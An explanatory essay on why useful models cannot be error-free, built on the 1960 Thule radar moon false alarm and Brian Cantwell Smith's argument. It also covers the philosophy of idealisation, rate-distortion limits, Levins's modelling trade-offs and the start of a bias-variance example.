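# Reliability and Correctness: Why Useful Models Cannot Be Free of Error and How Error Rates Are Assessed

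## The 1960 moonrise alarm and the difference between a correct act and a reliable agent

An act is correct when it is the right one in the circumstances. An agent is a person, machine or organisation that chooses actions using a model of its situation. A model is a simplified representation of part of the world, such as a road map or a radar program's rules for what counts as a missile. An agent's reliability is the probability that it does what its users require, under stated conditions and over a stated period or number of uses. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that people judge acts by their correctness and agents by their reliability, and that no reasoning inside a model can guarantee that an act will be right. His opening example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland mistook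 the rising moon for Soviet missiles.

### The alarm at Thule

The station stood near Thule Air Base in north-western Greenland and was the first of three in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Each of its four fixed antennas was 400 feet wide and swept two fan-shaped beams across the northern approaches to North America. When an object crossed the beams, computers estimated its path and where it would land, and the station sent the result to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs. The aim was to give at least fifteen minutes' notice of an attack.

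Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history, dates Thule's initial operation to 1 October 1960, four days before the alarm. Tests continued for months, and the Air Force did not declare the site ready even for manual operation until 31 December. Thule also lacked a second type of radar included in the original design, which would have tracked single objects and so reduced false alarms. It was cut from the first phase of construction for lack of money. Work on one began in October 1960 and ended in July 1961.

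The designers meant the radar to detect objects up to about 3,000 miles away, but it was powerful enough to pick up echoes from the moon, almost a quarter of a million miles away. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the project's engineer, Brainerd Holmes, reports that these echoes took 2.6 seconds to return and looked on the screens exactly like those of much nearer missiles. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away would return in about three hundredths of a second. But a radar sends out repeated pulses, and if its equipment times a late echo from a recent pulse rather than the one that produced it, the object looks much closer than it is.

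Donald MacKenzie's scholarly history *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), which the blog post *SAGE* (2011) quotes at length, describes software designed to track fast-rising missiles, not a distant, slowly rising moon. The software treated repeated echoes from one object as sightings of many objects, so the apparent attack kept growing. In the NORAD war room, an indicator above the map of Eurasia climbed to 5, which by MacKenzie's account meant 99.9 percent certainty of a missile attack.

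Smith credits the calm response to common sense at a hastily convened conference. International tension was not especially high, the system had only just come into use, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a 1972 book by Edmund Berkeley, which relied on newspaper and wire reports of December 1960. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) confirm its core in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Department of Defense. They record that moon echoes appeared in one of Thule's beams on 5 October and passed for a potential missile threat, but they explain the calm response differently. The computers had predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false. MacKenzie likewise reports that ellipses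 marking the targets should have formed on the map of North America and begun to shrink, but none appeared, and the "minutes to go" display showed nothing. The officers therefore had more than political judgement to go on, because the warning did not match the rest of the display.

Other details are less settled, including who deserves the credit. Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, credit an Air Force captain at Thule, whom NORAD had to speak to by telephone before it could pass the alert on. The captain suspected a malfunction, switched off the transmitter in the sector concerned, saw the echoes stop and concluded that they came from the moon. That test alone shows only that the radar's own pulses were causing the echoes, since echoes from real missiles would have stopped too. In *Time*'s account, the engineer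 Holmes worked out the answer at home in New Jersey after a telephone call got him out of bed. Rae, Lana and McCarty (2024), in *human error & the infallible computer*, an exchange on an academic mailing list, pass on the version in *Reader's Digest* of April 1961, in which the hero is Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander. MacKenzie considered that magazine article the best available account of the incident, so even the scholarly version relies on journalism.

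The sources also disagree about the mood and the date. Time describes a "frantic flap" with bombers waiting on the runways. Stone and Banner give the date as 6 September, which is probably a mistake, because the station started operating around the beginning of October according to both official histories. Smith adds that an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable, defeating an attempt to override the alarm, but this is hard to reconcile with a telephone check between Colorado and Thule.

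The repair is better documented. The contractor, the Radio Corporation of America, proposed a test that would have removed most but not all of the false alarms caused by the moon. In December 1960, a member of a visiting team from Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped design the system, realized that changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds would be enough. A pulse takes longer than that to reach the moon and return, so the radar was on another frequency when the echo arrived.

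### Smith's 1985 talk

Smith presented the paper in Budapest in the summer of 1985, at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war during a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. The United States was then planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against ballistic missiles nicknamed Star Wars. Smith cites an estimate that it would need at least ten million lines of code. Other systems under discussion would have computers make launch decisions within seconds, leaving people no time to consider evidence such as Khrushchev's whereabouts during the 1960 alarm.

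The Defense Department had meanwhile spent many millions of dollars on program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove programs correct. General Electric hoped to use it on the software in its washing machines. Verification compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, a specification that states precisely what a system should do and a program that gives the instructions for doing it. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification might be to deliver once to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program would have to give the directions, such as to drive four blocks north, turn right and stop at the grocer's. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification.

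Some computer scientists expected a great deal of such proofs. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2007) collects statements by C.A.R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field. Hoare held that people can in principle work out the consequences of running a program in any given environment "by means of purely deductive reasoning". He thought that once mathematicians had proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, people could predict the results with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics.

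Smith asked whether proving the 1960 warning system correct would have prevented the trouble with the moon, and answered no. The paper concentrates on the use of models. It mentions that existing proofs reached only to programs of several hundred lines, but sets size aside, along with hardware breakdowns and the behaviour of human operators. The paper circulated as a Stanford technical report before appearing in anthologies in 1991 and 1993.

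### Program, model and world

Smith's diagram shows a computer and its program on the left, the world on the right, and the model between them. A written description or a human thought could take the computer's place. Smith compares the model to a pair of glasses through which the system sees the world, and what it sees may differ from what is there.

Smith claims that formal methods address whether a program fits its model, but not whether the model fits the world. Program verification descends from model theory, a branch of logic that, despite its name, deals with how descriptions and programs correspond to a model. About the correspondence between model and world, Smith wrote, "we have no theory". This is partly because logicians developed their techniques largely for mathematics, where the question of whether a model fits the world hardly arises, since mathematical statements are about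 abstract structures. Smith's *Lecture Notes #13* (1984), from a programming course the year before, also point out that when a computation is about mathematical objects, the model and its subject are the same thing. In a warning system, they are different, because the subject is actual missiles.

Smith argues that the program at Thule worked correctly in terms of its model, but the model left out the moon. The Air Force's requirement of November 1957, as Ray summarises it, did call for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Some of the engineers probably also knew that radar could detect the moon, since the Millstone Hill radar in Massachusetts, the development model for the system's tracking radars, did pioneering work on this, according to Stone and Banner. Smith holds that every model has gaps of this kind, because a model that left nothing out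 would be unusable.

The officers at NORAD also reasoned from a model, in which the Soviet Union would not attack while its leader was in New York. That assumption was a simplification too, and on 5 October it helped them judge correctly that the alarm was false.

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is an occasion on which the system does the wrong thing. The omission of the moon was a fault from the time the designers settled on their model, and the failure came when the moon rose into the beam. Other faults are broken parts, as in a June 1980 incident described in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's routine messages should have reported zero missile launches, but the digit 2 had replaced some of the zeros, so 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles seemed to be on their way. The Pentagon blamed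 a 46-cent chip and a badly designed message format. Broken parts and incomplete models need different remedies, since replacing every chip at Thule would not have added the moon to the model, nor would a proof about the software have repaired NORAD's chip.

### Correct acts and reliable agents

Near the end of the paper, Smith observes that we call a person's acts correct or incorrect but call the person reliable, a term Smith considers "much more substantive". For systems too, only an individual action in its particular setting can be correct. Smith gives the example of a soldier leaving for war with instructions to obey the commander, help the other soldiers and honour the country. These instructions cannot cover every situation, and a soldier who follows an order to murder civilians faces a court martial. We expect people to notice when their instructions no longer fit the situation,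 but not to get it right every time. Smith adds that programs mostly gain acceptance in a similar way, by working tolerably well in real use for a long time, and the lecture notes describe the goal as "Acceptability, not perfection".

The two standards can give opposite results on the same day. Suppose two people forecast each evening whether it will rain the next day. One is a meteorologist, who is wrong on 5 days in 100, and the other tosses a coin and is wrong on 50. These figures are their error rates, meaning failures divided by opportunities to fail, which here are days but elsewhere might be tasks, hours or miles. One evening the meteorologist forecasts dry weather, the coin-tosser forecasts rain, and it rains. The coin-tosser was correct, but a farmer with hay to bring in should still rely on the meteorologist. The coin-tosser will be right on about half of the days the meteorologist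 gets wrong, which is 2.5 days in 100, or about nine a year.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. On 5 October 1960 the station's report was wrong, and NORAD was right to disbelieve it. The alarm proved that the station could fail but not how often it would, especially since it had been operating for only four days. NORAD's good decision is equally weak evidence of how it would decide on other days, since one reason for the decision was Khrushchev's location that week. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, made a similar point about the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, which also ended harmlessly. If they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, he argued, the same officials might have launched bombers or done something worse.

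## Why a useful model leaves things out

### Smith's argument from partiality

Smith calls models partial, because each leaves something out, and builds on this an argument in four steps.

1. The world has indefinitely many features.
2. People and computers can think or compute only by ignoring most of them.
3. An action takes place in the whole world, including the parts that the agent ignored.
4. Therefore no reasoning inside a model can guarantee that an action will be right.

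Smith gives the example of a computer that gives drugs to hospital patients. Its designers need a rule for how fast a patient absorbs the drug. They might make the rate proportional to the patient's weight, to body surface area, or to some function of weight, age and sex. If a child has the same shape as an adult but an eighth of the weight, the child has a quarter of the adult's surface area. A dose proportional to surface area would then be a quarter of the adult dose, twice as much as a dose proportional to weight. Both rules leave out many facts about the patient. Leaving out some of these, such as taste in music, does no harm, but failing kidneys could make either dose dangerous.

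Traffic lights also depend on a model. Their designers assume that a vehicle takes a certain time to cross the junction, and metal detectors under the road register waiting traffic. Bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger the detectors. Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the light for the cross traffic turned green.

The fourth step does not quite follow from the first three, because an agent can safely ignore a feature that doesn't affect whether its action is right, such as the patient's taste in music. The argument also depends on the premise that some ignored feature could make the action wrong and that the agent cannot rule this out by reasoning from the model alone. This premise is easy to accept for medicine and traffic, but less obvious for a machine that only does arithmetic.

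### Ladkin's reply

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin rejected Smith's general conclusion. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he argued that the word "model" can mean either a facsimile or an abstraction. A facsimile is a separate object that resembles the real one, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel. It has its own length, weight and material, which differ from the real aircraft's. An abstraction is a description that mentions some features and omits others.

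Smith wrote that every act of conceptualisation "does a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". Ladkin replied that omitting a feature does not make a description false. The statement "my jacket is red", for example, is true or false regardless of whether the speaker also mentions the jacket's size, buttons or pockets.

Ladkin also argued that some mathematical features may belong to the world itself. The philosopher of mathematics Penelope Maddy holds that a person looking at a bowl of five oranges directly perceives a set of five things. If she is right, someone who calculates with the number five is reasoning about the oranges and not about a replica of them. Ladkin's argument does not depend on Maddy being right, because even people who disagree with her can sensibly ask whether the number is part of the bowl of oranges, while it makes no sense to ask whether the wind-tunnel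 model is part of the aircraft.

Ladkin's remaining argument comes from an old dispute about perception. On a common reading of John Locke, people perceive only the ideas that outside objects cause in their minds. George Berkeley objected that they could then never check whether their ideas resembled the objects. For all they knew, a coffee cup might be causing the idea of a cauliflower. Ladkin applies this objection to models. If engineers had access only to their models, they could never compare them with the world, so they couldn't tell a good model from a useless one. If they have access to the world, they can sometimes describe the relevant feature directly, without a facsimile.

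Ladkin held that some systems, mainly ones that perform mathematical calculations, need no facsimile, and that people can prove them correct as long as the hardware works. He accepted that a drug dispenser does need one, in the form of a simplified imitation of the patient. He also conceded that there may be no exact way to establish that such a dispenser or a missile warning system will do what its users intend.

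### What survives of Smith's argument

Berkeley's objection works against the view that people have no access to the world, which Smith did not hold. Smith wrote that people often learn how good their models were by acting on them. His example is an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt and uses cameras or force sensors to check whether the wheel is in the position given by its model. This check covers only a few features of one wheel and happens after the robot has begun to act. Engineers therefore have enough access to the world to correct their models, but not enough to certify them in advance for every case. Ladkin's argument barely allows for this middle position.

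The red jacket is a better objection, though the philosopher Paul Teller would dispute even that example. In *Pan-Perspectival Realism Explained and Defended*, Teller argues that the world is too complicated for people to attach exact referents to their terms, even terms for things they can see. "Red" covers many shades, and a jacket with black buttons and faded elbows is not red all over. The sentence can still be true, but only because it is vague. An abstract of Teller's listed on PhilPeople's *Paul Teller* page describes representations as "never both completely precise and completely accurate". A drug dispenser can't be as vague, since it has to deliver a definite dose.

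An omission can become an error when a machine acts on it. Unlike a person describing a jacket, who can stop after one word, a traffic light has to show some colour at every moment. Designers who never thought about bicycles have only left something out. But if the light stays red whenever the detector finds no metal, the system in effect treats "no metal detected" as "nobody is waiting", which is false when a cyclist is at the line. Programmers call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that a program treats whatever is not on record as false. The program at Thule made the same kind of error with the moon.

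Ladkin is therefore right that leaving things out does not make a description false, and Smith's remark about violence goes too far. But the four steps do not depend on that remark. They require only the premises that a model leaves things out, which Ladkin largely accepts, and that something left out could matter.

### Abstraction and idealisation

Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between abstraction and idealisation. Abstraction means leaving features out of a description without saying anything about them. Idealisation means knowingly giving a false description because it is easier to work with. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones, for whom idealisation "requires the assertion of a falsehood" and abstraction only "the omission of a truth". A road map that leaves out trees is abstract, because it does not state that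 there are none. A calculation that sets the road's friction to zero is idealised.

Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that even the fundamental laws of physics are strictly false of real things. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but if the masses also carry electric charge, the actual force differs. The law gives the right total only when no other force is acting, which almost never happens. One reply is that the law correctly describes one component of the total force. Cartwright denied that such components are real, and held that the laws are true of the objects in physicists' models.

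Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, sorted idealisations by the reasons for making them:

- In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem so that they can solve it, and expect to remove the distortion later.
- In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that make a difference to what they want to explain.
- In multiple-models idealisation, they keep several incompatible models of one thing, each for a different job. Physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and use a shell model for others.

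Walmsley (2018) disputes Weisberg's classification of idealizations in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*. Walmsley argues that the minimalist kind is too minimal, and that the multiple-models kind misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important practice in which scientists use a group of models together.

The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, is a simple example of the Galilean kind. It relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant, and treats the molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another. Johannes van der Waals corrected for both in the equation (p + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, where a measures the attraction and b the room the molecules take up. When one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) fills 24.6 litres at 300 kelvin, its pressure is close to atmospheric, and the two equations give pressures that differ by about 0.4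 percent. When the same gas is compressed to one litre at that temperature, the ideal law gives 24.6 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation gives 22.1.

Corrections are not always this easy to add. *Deidealization* argues that models are much less flexible than philosophers have assumed, and that removing an idealisation is creative work rather than a simple reversal. Luo and Chua (2026) agree that the standard account of how idealisations are removed is unrealistic, but argue that physicists can still check their idealisations within a model, between models and through measurement.

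Scientists have no wish to remove some idealisations. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, gives the example of biologists who treat a population as infinite. In a finite population, a gene can become more or less common by chance, which is called genetic drift. An infinite population has no drift, so the biologists can see what other causes would do without it. Physicists who study dripping taps likewise treat the water near the point where a drop breaks off as a vertical line, and neglect gravity. With these simplifications, they can solve a very hard set of equations and explain why different liquids have the same shape as they break.

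Elgin argues that a full calculation for every liquid, even if it were possible, would hide this common pattern in detail. Someone could presumably still find the pattern by comparing the calculations, but to state it they would have to leave out the differences between the liquids, which amounts to making the simpler model.

In practice, a model that leaves things out often gets things wrong too. *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (Sánchez-Dorado, 2025) describes how Marie Tharp mapped the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s from scattered depth soundings. Tharp left out the water. She then had to invent shadows, as if the sun were shining on the underwater mountains, and she exaggerated the mountains' height forty times to make them visible. She and her colleagues filled the unsurveyed areas with what they called "educated guesses". The maps clearly showed a rift valley along the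 mid-ocean ridge and helped plate tectonics gain acceptance.

Sánchez-Dorado concludes that it is hard to separate abstraction cleanly from idealisation. She also quotes Collin Rice's point that a model of development which leaves out the environment gives a distorted picture of what genes contribute. Rice goes further in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, arguing that most idealised models are distorted throughout and do not divide into true and false parts. Elliott-Graves (2012) defends the distinction in *Abstract and Complete*, arguing that scientists abstract and idealise in different ways. Tharp's map seems compatible with that defence, since the missing water and the invented shadows differ even though one led to the other. But the map also shows that a modeller who means only to leave things out may end up distorting as well.

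Philosophers also disagree about whether an idealised model is false. Michael Kirchhoff claims in *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that idealisations neither represent nor misrepresent anything, so statements based on them are neither true nor false. Drayson replies, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, that nobody could use a model to reason about something it did not represent in any way. Drayson suggests an alternative from James Nguyen and Roman Frigg, on which an idealised model can be accurate if people do not read it literally. For example, a reader who knows the vertical exaggeration on Tharp's map can divide the drawn heights by forty, but one who doesn't will form false beliefs about the mountains.

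Teller doubts that science could do without inaccuracy even in the long run. His example, as Elgin reports it, is the speed of sound in dry air, which depends on temperature, pressure and the mix of gases. These all vary slightly within a sample, so no single exact speed is true of the whole sample. A physicist can give a range, which is true but imprecise, or treat the air as uniform and give one exact figure that is not quite true. The title of Teller's *Twilight of the Perfect Model Model* (2001) refers to the idea he opposes, that models should be judged against a perfectly exact and complete representation.

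### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should instead judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and adequate in a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. This distinction matches Smith's contrast between a correct act and a reliable agent. A climate scientist might use a poor model to work out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and get the right answer. The model would be adequate on that occasion, even if similar studies with it would often go wrong.

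Parker's example of adequacy in a type of use is a model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether water at certain places on the coast will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours. The model is adequate if forecasters following their usual method, in a climate like today's and without power cuts, are very likely to predict this correctly.

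Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on the combination of its subject, user, method, circumstances and goal. A mathematical model might be very accurate but too complicated for its users to learn anything from. A forecasting model might fail because a simplification magnifies the usual errors in its starting data, then succeed once those data improve. A model can also be wrong in many details and still be adequate if its errors cancel out.

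Parker describes a study by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who built a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. Planners had five years to explore many options, so the model had to be fast as well as accurate enough. The researchers checked whether its results for past years correctly placed water levels in important lakes above or below the points at which serious damage begins. They also checked whether experts found the modeled effects of dike changes on flood damage plausible. They could not test the long-range predictions directly, since at most one of the climate scenarios will happen. Parker notes that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough. Evaluators can use her view to decide what to look for, but it doesn't include a method for combining the evidence.

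She answers four objections:

- The standard may be too demanding. Joel Katzav points out that nobody can tell whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within stated margins of error, and proposes asking only whether they reveal real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to assess.
- It may be too narrow, since some scientists just want an accurate representation. Parker counts that as a purpose too.
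- It may blame a good model for a bad user. Parker replies that the verdict covers only that kind of use, and that the best remedy may be to change the method or the circumstances and keep the model.
- It may make accuracy seem unimportant. Parker agrees that highly accurate models are often desirable, but points out that scientists can fail just as badly with a model that is too slow or too hard to understand.

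The replies to the first two objections have a drawback. If almost anything can count as a purpose, the view rules out very little until someone states the purpose precisely. Evaluators can state it when they know what the model is for. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating some other variables.

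Bokulich and Parker extended the adequacy-for-purpose view to data models, which are cleaned-up or processed versions of data. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that adequacy for purpose may not be a good test when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use them. Her example comes from research on microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut.

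### How much a limited memory must lose

Information theory measures how much accuracy an agent with limited memory has to give up. Suppose an agent needs the answers to 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no. Storing every answer correctly takes 1,000 bits, but the agent has only 500. It could store half the answers and toss a coin for the rest. It would then get about 250 wrong, an error rate of 25 percent.

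The agent could use storage more efficiently by sorting the questions into groups of three and storing only the majority answer for each group. Three answers can form eight equally likely patterns. The stored answer is right for all three questions in two of these patterns, all yes and all no, and wrong for one question in each of the other six. The error rate is 6/8 × 1/3, which is again 25 percent, but this method uses a third of the full storage instead of half.

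Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out the best that any method could do. For questions of this kind the limit is

R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D).

D is the error rate the agent will tolerate, from 0 to one half. R(D), the rate-distortion function, is the smallest number of bits needed per question to keep errors within that rate. H(D) measures the uncertainty of an event with probability D, and rises from 0 when D is 0 to 1 when D is one half.

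The formula comes from a counting argument. For n questions there are 2ⁿ possible lists of answers. One stored record can stand for every list that differs from it in no more than Dn places, and when n is large there are roughly 2 to the power nH(D) such lists. To cover all the possibilities, the agent needs at least 2ⁿ divided by that number, or 2 to the power n(1 − H(D)), different records. Telling that many records apart takes n(1 − H(D)) bits. Shannon proved that, for long enough lists, some method comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

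With a tolerated error rate of 11 percent, the first part of H is 0.11 × 3.184 = 0.350 and the second is 0.89 × 0.168 = 0.150. They add up to 0.500, so R is also 0.500. Tolerating an 11 percent error rate therefore halves the storage needed.

| Tolerated error rate | Bits needed per question |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.71 |
| 11% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |

The same example can be used to compare abstraction with idealisation. Storing half the answers and nothing about the rest is abstraction, and everything in the agent's memory is then true. The best method is a form of idealisation, since about 110 of the 1,000 answers the agent reads back are false and it cannot tell which. But if the agent has to act on all 1,000 questions, it will be right about 890 times with the best method and only about 750 times with half the answers stored. Storing half might still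 be the better choice if the agent could decline to act on questions whose answers it had not stored.

Real facts are usually related to one another, unlike independent coin tosses. Tomorrow's weather resembles today's, and astronomers can work out centuries of eclipses from a few laws and measurements. Such regularities can let a short record cover many facts without error. The formula also treats every mistake as equally bad. Shannon's theory allows other ways of scoring mistakes, but someone has to choose one based on what the answers are for.

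### An agent inside the world it models

A bigger memory would not remove the problem, because the memory is part of the world. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who study the theory of artificial agents, discuss this in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A real agent is smaller than the environment that contains it, so it cannot hold a complete model of that environment. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent as if it could, and as if it stood outside its environment like someone playing a computer game.

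An agent's m-bit memory can be in 2ᵐ states. If the world consists of that memory and one more independent bit, it has twice as many states, so at least two states of the world must correspond to the same memory state. The agent cannot distinguish them using its memory alone. Regularities help because the agent need not store what it can work out, but they do not help with details that vary independently.

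A model's lack of room for the rest of the world is a more basic limit than the difficulty of describing itself. A complete copy of the world would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end, but self-description can be possible. For example, a program can print its own full text. Self-prediction can still fail for a different reason: an agent that always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do can never predict itself correctly.

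Anyone who models an agent from outside faces similar limits. The forum post *Reducing Agents* describes an imaginary robot programmed to fire a laser at anything its camera registers as blue. An observer might model the robot as wanting to get rid of blue things. If someone then fits a lens that inverts the colours, the observer would expect the robot to resist the lens or correct for it, but the robot will start shooting at yellow things. Any model shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the robot's behaviour in every situation will make a wrong prediction in some situation. The post claims this of any model simpler than the robot's source code, which is too strong, since source code can contain redundant instructions and a shorter program might behave identically. An observer who only ever meets the robot without the lens may still predict it well by assuming that it wants to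 get rid of blue things.

### Incomplete, false or wrong for some use

These arguments strongly support the claim that models of the world are incomplete. Smith and Ladkin agree that this is true of most practical systems, and the counting arguments show that a small memory cannot record a larger world whose details vary independently. The exceptions are subjects such as arithmetic, where a short set of rules can settle every question needed for a particular task.

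The claim that all models are false has less support. Many models contain deliberate falsehoods, and Teller may be right that any completely precise description of the physical world is slightly inaccurate. But a vague or incomplete description can be true, and Smith's four steps don't show otherwise.

No model is right for every use, because every model is incomplete. If a model omits a feature that cannot be worked out from what it contains, nobody can use the model to answer questions about that feature. A road map without trees may be all a driver needs, but it will not help someone who wants to count trees.

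A model that leaves things out can still be right for a given use and very likely to succeed at it. To guarantee success, someone would have to show that nothing the model omits could make the action wrong. This cannot be shown from the model alone, because the model contains no information about what it omits. The designers of Smith's traffic lights could have checked their timings and metal detectors against the model repeatedly without learning about bicycles.

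## How much detail a model should have, and what its errors cost

Smith's paper ends by describing an "inherent conflict" between the power of analysis and sensitivity to the world's infinite richness. Treating many different cases alike gives a model analytical power, because people can draw conclusions about all of them from a few facts, but the model then leaves out the differences between those cases. A more detailed dosing rule for Smith's drug dispenser could suit each patient better, but its designers would need data on many more patients to learn the effect of each added factor. Smith did not say how severe the conflict is, or whether every added detail reduces analytical power.

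### Levins on generality, realism and precision

Biologists had faced the same conflict two decades earlier. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considered how to model populations that vary in genes, age and physical condition while they evolve alongside other species in a changing environment. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Levins wrote that even good computers could not solve the equations, and that the solutions would be algebraic expressions too complicated to mean anything to a biologist. Computers are now far more powerful, but that does not help biologists measure the quantities or understand the solutions.

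Levins wanted models that were general, realistic and precise, and held that nobody could maximise all three. He described three strategies:

- Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few factors that affect one species over a short time, and obtained exact predictions for that case.
- Most physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. Their general equations for predators and prey ignored time lags and the effect of crowding, and they hoped that small departures from reality would cause only small errors in the conclusions.
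- Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models stated only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and so predicted only the direction of a difference, for example between tropical and temperate species.

Levins recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently, and trusting the results they share, because a result from one model may depend on its particular simplifications. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. Three of his models led to the same conclusion, that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions. Such agreement is weak evidence if all the models share the same false assumption. The first two ignored genetics and assumed that evolution moves populations towards the best available outcome, so he added a third with a simple genetic system.

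Levins also described a conclusion that fails this test, that a high natural growth rate leads to a smaller average population. Biologists can derive it from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its natural growth rate and K the number the environment can support. In this equation, a high r makes a population above K shrink faster. But the result can reverse if the modeller subtracts a term px for animals killed by outside predators. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

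Levins's list of what general models leave out includes factors with small effects and factors that have large effects "but only in rare cases". The moon was a factor of the second kind for the radar at Thule.

### Which trade-offs are real

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised Levins's claim in 1993, using definitions that Plutynski (2006) quotes. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it includes more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it generates point predictions. Under these definitions, a modeller can sometimes improve a model in every respect at once. For instance, the equation dx/dt = rx describes unlimited growth. The logistic equation adds the limit K and includes the first equation as the special case in which K is infinite. It therefore applies to more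 populations and includes one more variable, and once someone has measured r and K, its predictions are just as exact.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had denied only that people could maximise all three qualities together, not that they could increase all three. Almost any change to a poor model will improve it in several ways. As the model gets better, fewer such changes remain, until any further gain in one quality reduces another. He asked why anyone would stop adding terms if extra terms always helped.

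Levins also argued that adding variables does not always make a model more realistic. The statement that plants need nutrients is vague but true. A model that replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium is more detailed, but it wrongly implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium do not matter.

Later philosophers tried to establish which of these trade-offs are unavoidable. Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defended Levins by reading his claim as being about what people with limited abilities can do when studying complex systems. Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguished three types of trade-off. In a strict trade-off, raising one quality always lowers the other. In a weaker type, nobody can raise both at once, although one may rise while the other stays the same. In the weakest,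 which they named after Levins, the only limit is that nobody can maximise both.

Precision and generality conflict as a matter of logic. Suppose a model gives the yearly growth of fish populations as 2 to 8 percent. If a biologist narrows the range to 4 to 6 percent, the model stops applying to some possible populations. It may still apply to every actual population, if they all grow at rates within the narrower range, but narrowing the range can never make it apply to more of them.

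Trade-offs that involve realism depend more on circumstances. Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on how well models represent things and have missed many practical trade-offs. From three case studies, Rice concludes that the experiment-applicability trade-off is not a strict theoretical limit and that the best way to handle it depends heavily on context. Gelfert (2013), in *Strategies of model-building in condensed matter physics*, disputes the view that physics, unlike biology, is free of trade-offs.

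Smith was therefore right that there is a conflict, but not every added detail causes it. Designers could easily have added the moon to the Thule model, as the later repair showed. The conflict becomes serious when modellers run short of data, computing time or the ability to understand their own results. Statisticians can calculate the point at which data run short.

### Bias and variance

Imagine that a team could repeat a whole study many times, collecting new data each time. The *bias* of its estimate is the difference between the average of all those estimates and the true value. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The expected squared error is then

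expected squared error = bias² + variance.

To see why, write the error of one estimate as its distance from the average estimate plus the bias. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part and twice their product. The product averages out to zero, because the estimates fall above and below their own average by equal amounts overall. (Anyone who predicts a single new observation also faces the random variation in that observation, which no choice of model can remove.)

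Suppose a bus company wants to know the average delay on each of its 20 routes. On any one route, delays vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 minutes (a variance of 100). The routes' true averages differ much less, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes (a variance of 4). The company has five observations for each route.

The detailed model estimates a separate average for each route. Each estimate uses only five observations, so its variance is 100/5 = 20. The estimates have no bias, so the expected squared error is also 20.

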